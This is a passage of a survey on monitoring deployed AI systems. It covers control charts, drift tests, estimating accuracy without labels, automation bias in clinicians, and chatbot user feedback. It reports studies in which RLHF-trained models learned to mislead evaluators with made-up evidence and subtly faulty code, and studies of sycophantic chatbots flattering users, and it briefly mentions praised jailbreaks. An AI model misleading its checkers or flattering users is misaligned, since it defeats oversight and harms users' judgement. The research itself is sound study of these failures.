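| 116 | 5 | 2.65 | 3.35 |

The alarm comes at case 116. About 68 correct cases cancel one error, so the total tends to climb when more than about one case in 69 is an error and to fall when fewer are.

This run was unusually bad, with six errors in 116 cases. On average, a chart with a limit of 3 takes about 600 cases to notice a doubling from 1% to 2%, and gives a false alarm about once every 7,000 cases when nothing is wrong. Statisticians call these two averages the out-of-control and in-control run lengths. As *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains, whoever sets the limit wants the former short and the latter long. Raising the limit lengthens both, though by very different amounts:

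| Limit | Cases between false alarms | Cases to notice the doubling | Hospital, 20 labels a day | Chatbot, 10,000 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,000 | 600 | false alarm once a year, notices in 30 days | false alarm every 17 hours, notices in 1.5 hours |
| 4 | 22,000 | 850 | every 3 years, 43 days | every 2 days, 2 hours |
| 10 | 9.5 million | 2,400 | every 1,300 years, 4 months | every 2.6 years, 6 hours |

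Each extra point on the limit makes false alarms about three times rarer but adds only about 250 cases to the delay. With plenty of labels, the chatbot operator can have almost no false alarms and still learn of the change the same day. For the hospital, every reduction in false alarms adds weeks of delay. A different chart would not avoid this, at least for the change the hospital's chart is designed to find. According to *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), a CUSUM tuned to a particular change detects it faster on average than any other chart with the same interval between false alarms.

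Hubig and colleagues tried the method on German hospital data, where the existing system compares yearly averages and can take up to a year and a half to respond to a problem. They set each hospital's limit so that a hospital with no decline would have a 5% chance of an alarm over the year. Of 261 charts for Bavarian hospitals in 2017, 34 signalled. About 13 would have signalled anyway if no hospital had got worse, so many of the alarms may have been false.

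Small hospitals were the hardest to monitor. If a complication normally occurs in 1.25% of patients, a hospital with seven relevant patients a year has a 92% chance of seeing no cases that year. If the odds of the complication double, that chance is still 84%, so in most years the hospital would record zero cases whether or not the odds had doubled.

### When an alarm changes the treatment

A CUSUM needs outcomes that the model has not altered, which is a problem in hospitals because doctors act on a model's warnings. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, ask whether a hospital can monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment. The overall error rate among these patients can mislead because doctors treat those with high predicted risks, so the untreated patients are mostly low-risk. If doctors come to trust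 the model more, the mix of untreated patients changes, and so does the error rate, even if the model is as good as before.

The proposed solution is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. If the model gives a group of untreated patients a 60% risk, about 60% of them should fall ill, however many similar patients doctors treated. Feng and colleagues prove that this works if treated and untreated patients with the same prediction would fall ill at the same rate without treatment. It also works if those rates differ by a constant amount, because a constant bias cancels out when the hospital looks only for changes.

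One version of the CUSUM adds up the gaps between predicted and actual outcomes. Often nobody knows exactly how well the model performed at first, so the procedure estimates this from an initial set of patients and refines the estimate as more arrive. It sets the control limit by repeatedly simulating the outcomes the same patients would have if nothing had changed. The limit therefore adjusts to the mix of patients, which keeps the chance of a false alarm near a chosen level. In simulations, false alarms were more frequent than intended when the initial set of patients was small.

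Trust in the model can still delay detection. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 60% now have an actual risk of 80%. By the formula above, the hospital needs about 33 untreated patients from this group to notice the change. That takes 66 patients if doctors treat half the group, and 660 if they treat 95%.

Feng and colleagues simulated three levels of doctors' trust in the model. At the highest level, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This delayed the alarm substantially when the change in risk was concentrated among high-risk patients. When low-risk patients' risk changed just as much, trust had little effect on the delay, because plenty of them remained untreated. A hospital that expects a change among high-risk patients may therefore need to withhold the model's advice for a few randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical.

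The procedure is also less reliable if doctors change their habits as the model deteriorates. In a simulation where they began to rely more on information missing from the records at that point, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%. Retraining also delays alarms. After a small change, a continually retrained model set off an alarm less than half the time, because retraining had often corrected it before the chart accumulated enough evidence. After a large change, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients.

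Feng and colleagues also replayed real records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicted nausea after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019. The chart started to climb in May 2020, after the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs. It did not signal until late 2020, about half a year later, even though the outcome was known almost immediately and the researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm.

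Monitoring designs can differ greatly in how long they take to detect the same problem. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares monitoring charts in a simulation of a model that predicts hospital readmissions. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the quickest to detect a change in the whole population, but among the slowest in other cases. Part of its speed was spurious, because its measure of accuracy had already dropped when the model went into use. Of the charts that accounted for treatment, the best looked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup. Randomizing treatment helped only when the change affected the treatment that doctors chose less often.

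### Tests for drift in the inputs

When labels are late or missing, an operator can still monitor the inputs. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or in how they relate to the right answer. A drift test compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the training data, and raises an alert if they differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no labels, so it can run from the first day of deployment.

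The population stability index (PSI), a common measure of drift, sorts each input's values into bands and adds up how far the share of cases in each band has moved. With 10 bands and 100 cases, each band holds about 10 cases, but counts of 7 or 13 are normal, and this variation can raise the index even when there is no drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that PSI often gave false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 cases.

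Testing more inputs makes false alarms more likely. If a lender tests 50 independent inputs every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm that day. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each input must show a much larger change before it triggers an alarm. In the simulations, this greatly reduced false alarms but often made the tests miss real drift.

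The same trade-off applies to conversational systems. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a drift monitor on safety classifiers, the programs that screen chatbot traffic for harmful content, in 800 simulated combinations of classifier and shift. The monitor raised an alarm in every combination, but in 106 of them it did so before the shift began or also raised an alarm on a matched stream with no shift. Shortening the monitor's window to 100 inputs brought alarms about seven steps earlier but produced slightly more false ones.

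A drift alarm may correctly detect a change that does no harm. A lender that opens a branch in a new town will see different applicants, but its model may handle them well. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, therefore separates harmful shifts from benign ones. With 1,280 labelled cases, it counted a shift as harmful only if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the most that chance would plausibly explain under its statistical bound. Seven of the shifts it tested were benign by this standard, so an alarm on any of them counted as false. But a real drop of three points, or about 38 more errors in 1,280 cases, would also count as benign. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead aims to raise an alarm only when performance itself has fallen too far,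 with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

### Estimates of accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate the error rate itself. Reweighting is the simplest to follow. Suppose a model was 95% accurate for younger patients and 80% for older ones in a test with equal numbers of each, or 87.5% overall. If 80% of current patients are older, the estimated accuracy becomes 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80% = 83%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that only the mix of inputs has changed. If the model has also become less accurate for older patients, the estimate will still be 83%.

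Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence scores. Suppose a model was 85% accurate in testing, and 85% of its test answers had a confidence score above 0.7. If only 70% of its answers at a new hospital score above 0.7, the method estimates 70% accuracy there. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improved several methods of this kind by setting separate thresholds or corrections for each answer category, since models tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones.

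In three image classification tasks with 197 kinds of shift, the improvement reduced the average gap between estimated and true accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points across all methods, and from 4.5 to 2.9 for the best method. Gaps of this size are small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to detect a rise in errors from 1% to 2%. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of cases of a given type that the model correctly identifies, were still off by about 15 points on average. When the new data contained only the two rarest categories, the accuracy estimates were still off by about 22 points.

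*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), a study of radar systems, reports similar precision. Its more stable method produced estimates that were mostly within ten percentage points of the true error rate. The method uses the proportions of each target type in the training data as its reference, so it is least reliable when those proportions have changed in the field.

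### Why some labels are always needed

No method can estimate accuracy from inputs and outputs alone without some such assumption, because the right answers can change while the inputs and outputs stay the same. Suppose people ask a chatbot who the prime minister is, and it gives the correct name. The next day a new prime minister takes office. People ask the same question and the chatbot gives the same name with the same confidence, but the answer is now wrong. Any formula that uses only the questions, answers and confidence scores gives the same accuracy estimate on both days, so the estimate is wrong on at least one of them.

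The same argument applies to a lender. A recession can make applicants with the same incomes and credit histories less likely to repay without changing anything on their application forms. Input tests and confidence scores are useful for changes that affect the inputs, such as a new scanner or a broken data feed. Detecting other changes requires correct answers for at least a sample of recent cases, or outside knowledge such as the news of the election.

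### The harm done before correction

A long detection lag is costly to the extent that failures accumulate in the meantime:

harm before correction = failures per day × harm per failure × days until fixed

When errors double from 1% to 2%, the hospital with 20 cases a day has 0.2 extra failures a day for the 40 days it takes to notice, or eight in all. A chatbot with 10,000 answers a day, all labelled, has 100 extra failures a day but takes only two hours to notice, so its total is also about eight. The totals match because both operators need 800 cases to notice the change. The harm per failure differs, however. Eight wrong answers to casual questions may waste an hour of people's time in total, whereas eight missed cases of sepsis could lead to several deaths.

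Late or partial labels raise the total number of extra failures. The lender makes about 81 extra errors in its 405 days, roughly 73 of them because of the one-year wait. If the chatbot gives a million answers a day and its operator labels only 10,000 of them, about 800 extra failures occur in the same two hours. Even after detection, failures continue until the operator finds and fixes the cause.

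Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses a related idea to divide up the problem of making AI systems do what people want. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A system may then behave badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much, so developers don't have to foresee every difficult case. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do irreversible damage before the system can be corrected.

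The formal version aims for a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, that grows no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. Here *T* is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and *k* is the number of decisions that pass before new data can influence the system. The product ρ*k* is the damage possible before retraining. If ρ is 1 and *k* is 100, the formula gives 100,000 for a million decisions, or 0.1 each, and a million for 100 million decisions, or 0.01 each. The true bound also includes an unknown constant. The average loss shrinks with use, but this doesn't help if the damage possible before retraining includes a catastrophe. The proof covers only a simple class of learning problems, and Christiano's argument that neural networks behave similarly is informal.

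Where a single failure is intolerable, the evidence has to come before deployment, and collecting it can take years. By the rule of three, a hospital with 20 cases a day would need about four years of results without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases.

Christiano's argument also assumes that the training signal correctly measures how good each decision was. This assumption fails when a lender wrongly refuses a loan, because the lender never gets a repayment record that could correct the model. The setting can still look low-stakes, since each refusal may do limited harm. Christiano warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

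## Controlled experiments: whether people notice an AI's errors

A control chart includes only the errors that someone has recognised, and in ordinary use nobody knows how many go unrecognised. Experiments can measure the share that people miss, because researchers plant errors in an AI's output, or pick outputs they already know to be wrong, and count how many of them the participants catch.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

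*Is That Clear?* (2026) measured noticing and reporting separately. Participants reviewed chatbot text, some of which contained a planted flaw, and could agree with the flawed paragraph or ask for changes. They said they noticed the flaw in 50% of the flawed responses, but they named it in a request for changes in only 38%. Those who only suspected that something was wrong agreed with the flawed paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who noticed nothing (92%).

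Another group, whose chatbot asked clarifying questions, named the flaw in 30% of flawed responses, and the difference from 38% could be due to chance. They named 23% of the flaws next to a clarifying question and 37% of the others. Perhaps they assumed the chatbot had taken care of anything it had just asked about.

When participants noticed a flaw, they named it 72% of the time. Their task included asking for changes, so ordinary users probably report a much smaller share of the errors they notice.

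People miss errors even when their assignment is to find them. *VArsity* (2025) describes a class of 30 power engineering students who looked for three mistakes in ChatGPT's solution to a problem. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. The class found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know how to proceed.

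In an older and better-known experiment, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), 12 programmers compared pairs of answers to coding questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a person on the forum Stack Overflow. They had more ways to check the answers, since they could search the web and run the code. Each got through about five questions in 20 minutes, and together they missed 39% of the wrong answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the pairs, and 77% of those answers were wrong. Seven of the 12 said that the thorough, readable explanations had convinced them.

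The 39% is a rough figure because the study had only 12 participants, 11 of them students. It also used the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, which made errors in 52% of its answers to 517 questions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't mean people catch a larger share of those that remain.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. Scepticism and digital literacy helped people find the right answer after the chatbot gave a wrong one.

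### Models trained on human approval

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to produce outputs that this second model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to spot.

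In one task, 35 evaluators read a model's answer to a question about a long passage and the model's argument for it, then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. Wen and colleagues compared outputs from before and after training, using only problems the model got wrong both times.

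| Task | Training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, so an operator who tracked only approval would have concluded that the model had improved.

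The evaluators checked the trained model's programs no less carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, and some of its faulty programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the training signal was the cause.

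The models were small, and the programming signal came from automatic tests used to imitate human checking. The question task was very hard to do properly in three minutes, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The result therefore applies best to people who check in a hurry, as many chatbot users do.

### Preference for flattering answers

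Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight turns.

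In the live chats, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In one of the imagined disputes, participants rated a reply lower if they believed an AI had written it, but flattery swayed them just as much.

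There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a high rating doesn't prove that someone missed an error. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence of missed errors, because the flattering reply contradicted a crowd's verdict.

Collecting more ratings would not correct this problem, because users don't report errors they overlook, such as a wrong date, and they rate bad advice highly when they enjoy it. Training on those ratings can make the chatbot even more flattering. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

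### Wrong advice to clinicians

In medical decisions, the person checking the AI is usually a professional. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite grounds to doubt it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

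A team at the University of Nottingham measured errors of omission in breast screening. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers without the tool but only 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' gaze settled on these images slightly less often, and for slightly less time, when they used the tool.

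The tool's false alarms, by contrast, did not make readers worse. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% without the tool. They still raised an alarm on most of these women. The tool showed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers.

False alarms misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. Without AI, these readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, they rated only 7 of 30 as unremarkable. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. The study had only nine readers, so the contrast between experience levels is based on a few people.

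The most widely cited figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
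|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers did not test the same radiologists without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify, so the drop does not measure automation bias alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors in training, has a similar weakness. It scores every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the doctor would have made the same mistake without AI.

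### Whether explanations help

An explanation might let a reader see that an AI has reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing problems from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Advice from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With effects of this size, the AI would lower overall accuracy if more than about one case in five received biased advice.

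Half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With these explanations, biased advice lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. For the explanations to help, clinicians had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant and then discount the advice, and few seem to have done both.

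Later results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, covers a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the relevant areas raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The study measured overall accuracy, not accuracy when the AI was wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested people without medical training who were reading radiology reports. In tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, an explanation of the AI's prediction moved them towards the right answer. Explanations can apparently give readers new information to consider, but the evidence is too thin to rely on them as a safeguard.

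### Reviewers in hiring and lending

Experiments in hiring and lending usually test whether reviewers correct a biased system rather than whether they catch individual errors, because outcomes for rejected people are missing.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used a system designed to be fair and others used a discriminatory one, and the two groups were equally likely to follow the advice. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias by nationality. An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) adds that participants largely ignored the advice, so blind obedience does not explain their failure to correct the discriminatory system.

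Participants followed AI advice much more closely in a hiring experiment that *BiasLab* (2026) summarises. Without AI, people selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. With recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Human review did not reliably remove the bias in either experiment.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a better result, using a gender-fairness score on which higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, while the candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791. Candidates whom recruiters found by hand scored 0.813. Human selection therefore made the shortlists fairer, but the score describes whole groups of candidates, so it cannot show that a recruiter corrected any particular wrong rejection.

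A reviewer who handles one application at a time is badly placed to notice discrimination, because each rejection may look reasonable and the pattern may appear only across hundreds of them. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

### What makes people better at catching errors

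Expertise helps people notice an AI's errors, but even experts sometimes miss many of them. The most experienced readers were not swayed by false alarms about aneurysms, but the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled incorrectly. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting wrong answers about it, although with 12 participants they could have detected only a very strong one.

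Recording an independent answer first has more promise in medicine than in the chatbot experiments. The Nottingham readers caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone. A clinic would probably keep most of those catches if its readers recorded their own reading before they saw the AI's marks, and if the marks could add suspicions but never remove them. But someone would have to read every case in full, which would cancel much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and there would probably be more false alarms.

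*Who Thinks First?* (2026) tested a lighter version with 398 people who judged flawed passages. One group had to engage with the task before a chatbot unlocked, another had the chatbot from the start, and a third only had to wait for a comparable time. Engaging first did not help people detect more flaws. The published percentages imply that people who engaged first and people with immediate access both detected about 49%. But those who engaged first correctly identified the type of 90% of the flaws they detected, compared with 78% for those with immediate access. That is useful later in the detection chain, because an engineer can do more with a report that describes the problem correctly.

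The role of time is less clear. In Wen and colleagues' question task, the answer key came from groups who had worked on the same passages without a time limit, so lack of time was surely part of the hurried evaluators' problem. But more time may achieve little without a good method. The students who tested programs spent longer on the trained model's code and made more mistakes.

Whether people notice an error seems to depend heavily on how easily they can check the answer. Kabir and colleagues observed that programmers often missed errors when confirming them required running code or reading long documentation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The programmers asked for links to official documentation and a way to run code beside the answer, but a loan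 officer reviewing a refusal has nothing comparable to consult.

Dratsch made other suggestions to RSNA, the radiology society, that his experiment did not test. A system could display the probability of each output, and hospitals could teach radiologists how it produces those outputs and make radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions.

### Human review as a safeguard

These results are evidence against relying on human reviewers to detect errors, but reviewers do catch some. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that reading. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice from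 an algorithm. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with repeated use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Reviewers seem to do best when an error is visible and conflicts with something they know. A false mark on an image shows a radiologist where to look. When the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has to find it unaided, and the lack of a mark suggests that there is nothing to find.

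A reviewer must also leave correct decisions alone, and this matters more when the system is already accurate. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions. She corrects 25 errors and introduces 38, so the total rises from 50 to 63. If the system had made 200 errors instead, the same reviewer would have corrected 100 and introduced 32, and the total would have fallen to 132.

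Studies of real decisions and reader studies both show signs of this problem. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cites research on 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to hire worse employees. In the double-reading study, final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, because the second readers could not fully make up for the AI's extra false alarms. The hiring review concludes that human review is weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

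### From the laboratory to daily use

Experiments include far more errors than a working system would produce, because otherwise they would need thousands of participants or cases. In Dratsch and colleagues' main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer in real screening, but 40 of the 60 cases in the Nottingham experiment did, and Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases.

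The high error rate could bias the results in either direction. Participants who see many mistakes may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work, where a reviewer who has seen 99 correct outputs in a row has little reason to examine the hundredth closely. But an experiment that first builds participants' trust and then gives them many wrong suggestions may produce more automation bias than a doctor would show with a familiar tool whose weaknesses she knows.

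Experiments also differ from real use in their stakes and resources. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct judgements, while a chatbot user checking a recipe gains little from extra care. A doctor at work can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, none of which is possible in an experiment that uses a written case.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could not tell the two sets apart much better than chance, so the physicians probably did not just copy the chatbot's text, although laboratory results might suggest that they would. The comparison did not test whether they would have caught a wrong suggestion.

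Researchers can also plant errors only where they know the correct answer. Later tests can confirm a cancer, but no one can observe whether a real applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it (the selective labels problem). Researchers therefore cannot directly measure how many mistaken refusals reviewers notice, even in a laboratory.

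## Observation of chatbots: conversation logs and user ratings

A chatbot operator has something a lender lacks, a log of every question and every answer. But the log doesn't show which answers were right, so the operator has to work that out from what users did next. Explicit feedback is feedback that users give on purpose, such as a rating. Implicit feedback consists of signs in their ordinary behaviour, such as asking the same question again. Most of these signals have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

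| Signal | Possible failure | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | The answer was bad | The answer was right but unwelcome |
| Written report | The user found an error | The user misunderstood a correct answer |
| Rephrased question | The answer missed the point | The first question was unclear |
| Correction | The model made a mistake | The user is wrong or has changed their mind |
| Abandoned session | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |
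| Loss in a side-by-side test | The answer was worse than its rival | The rival only looked better, or both were wrong |

Operators can also have an AI model read whole conversations and sort them, for example by topic or by how satisfied the user seems.

Implicit feedback can be as clear as a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet and then has to write "I said YES or NO only." Other follow-ups are harder to interpret because, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out, the user may be moving on to the next step of the task or may now want something different.

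### How often users say anything

Few people press the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers held about 6,300 conversations and sent about 36,000 messages. They rated roughly 200 replies, or 0.6%. An AI model that classified the tone of their messages labeled about 8% as positive or negative, and most of those were negative.

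Tone is a rough guide, though. The researchers checked 50 messages from each category by hand and agreed with 85% of the "negative" labels but only 75% of the "neutral" ones. If a quarter of the roughly 27,000 neutral messages expressed pleasure or annoyance, the model missed more than twice as many such messages as it found. An early version also labelled pasted error messages as anger. A third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so there was no reaction to analyse. Those developers may have been satisfied or given up.

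Other behaviour was a weaker signal. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. Developers who sounded unhappy in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to return in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). None of this measures whether the replies were correct. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be annoyed by a correct reply they don't understand, or pleased with code that contains a subtle bug.

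Asking for feedback greatly increases coverage. In a trial of an AI agent for genetic diagnosis, described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked participants to submit feedback after each analysis. The number of submissions was between 67% and 100% of each person's number of conversations. But people tend to be generous when asked for a score. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), many users gave a chatbot a perfect five, while their interview answers about the same conversation implied a wider spread of scores, including a good number of ones and twos.

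### Feedback inside the conversation

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that a small number of heavy users dominate WildChat, so its users are not typical. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare anonymous models, so many of its questions are meant to test the models rather than meet a real need.

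The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. A message could contain praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying it was wrong and explaining how to fix it, or asking for something the answer had left out. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

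Feedback was very common by this definition. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Almost all of it was negative. These rates are far above the 8% in the Google study mainly because Liu and colleagues counted polite requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which have no emotional tone. Long conversations probably also over-represent problems, since a user who gets a good answer has less reason to keep writing. The LMSYS rates are hard to generalise from because earlier researchers chose those conversations because they contained feedback.

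Reading conversations by hand does not scale, so Liu and colleagues used a small AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to label them. On complete conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. For every 100 messages with feedback, it would therefore find 36 and wrongly flag 23 others. An operator who tracked the number of flagged messages over time might see it rise because users had started to complain in words that the model detects more easily.

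Negative feedback can have causes other than a bad answer. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies whether users reacted positively, negatively or not at all, so they were not a major cause. Badly written requests contributed somewhat to negative feedback in LMSYS, where the requests that led to complaints were slightly worse than average, but not in WildChat.

Praise was the more misleading signal, because an operator who counted it as success would count some safety failures as successes. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others, and when the researchers read some of them, they found users congratulating the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts at "jailbreaking", or talking a model out of its safety rules.

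#### Why it was noisy for training

Liu and colleagues tested whether users' complaints, by revealing what was wrong with an answer, can help developers train a better model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each answer that users had complained about in two ways, once using the complaint and once starting afresh from the original question. They then trained two small models on the results.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on the answers that used complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions, it lowered scores in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model learns from complaints to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its answers worse when the user has already spelled out what they want.

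### User feedback and AI judges

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the scoring was at fault and that the feedback was better than these results suggest. Liu and colleagues used AI models to score the answers, and such models may fail to notice when an answer fixes the problem the user raised.

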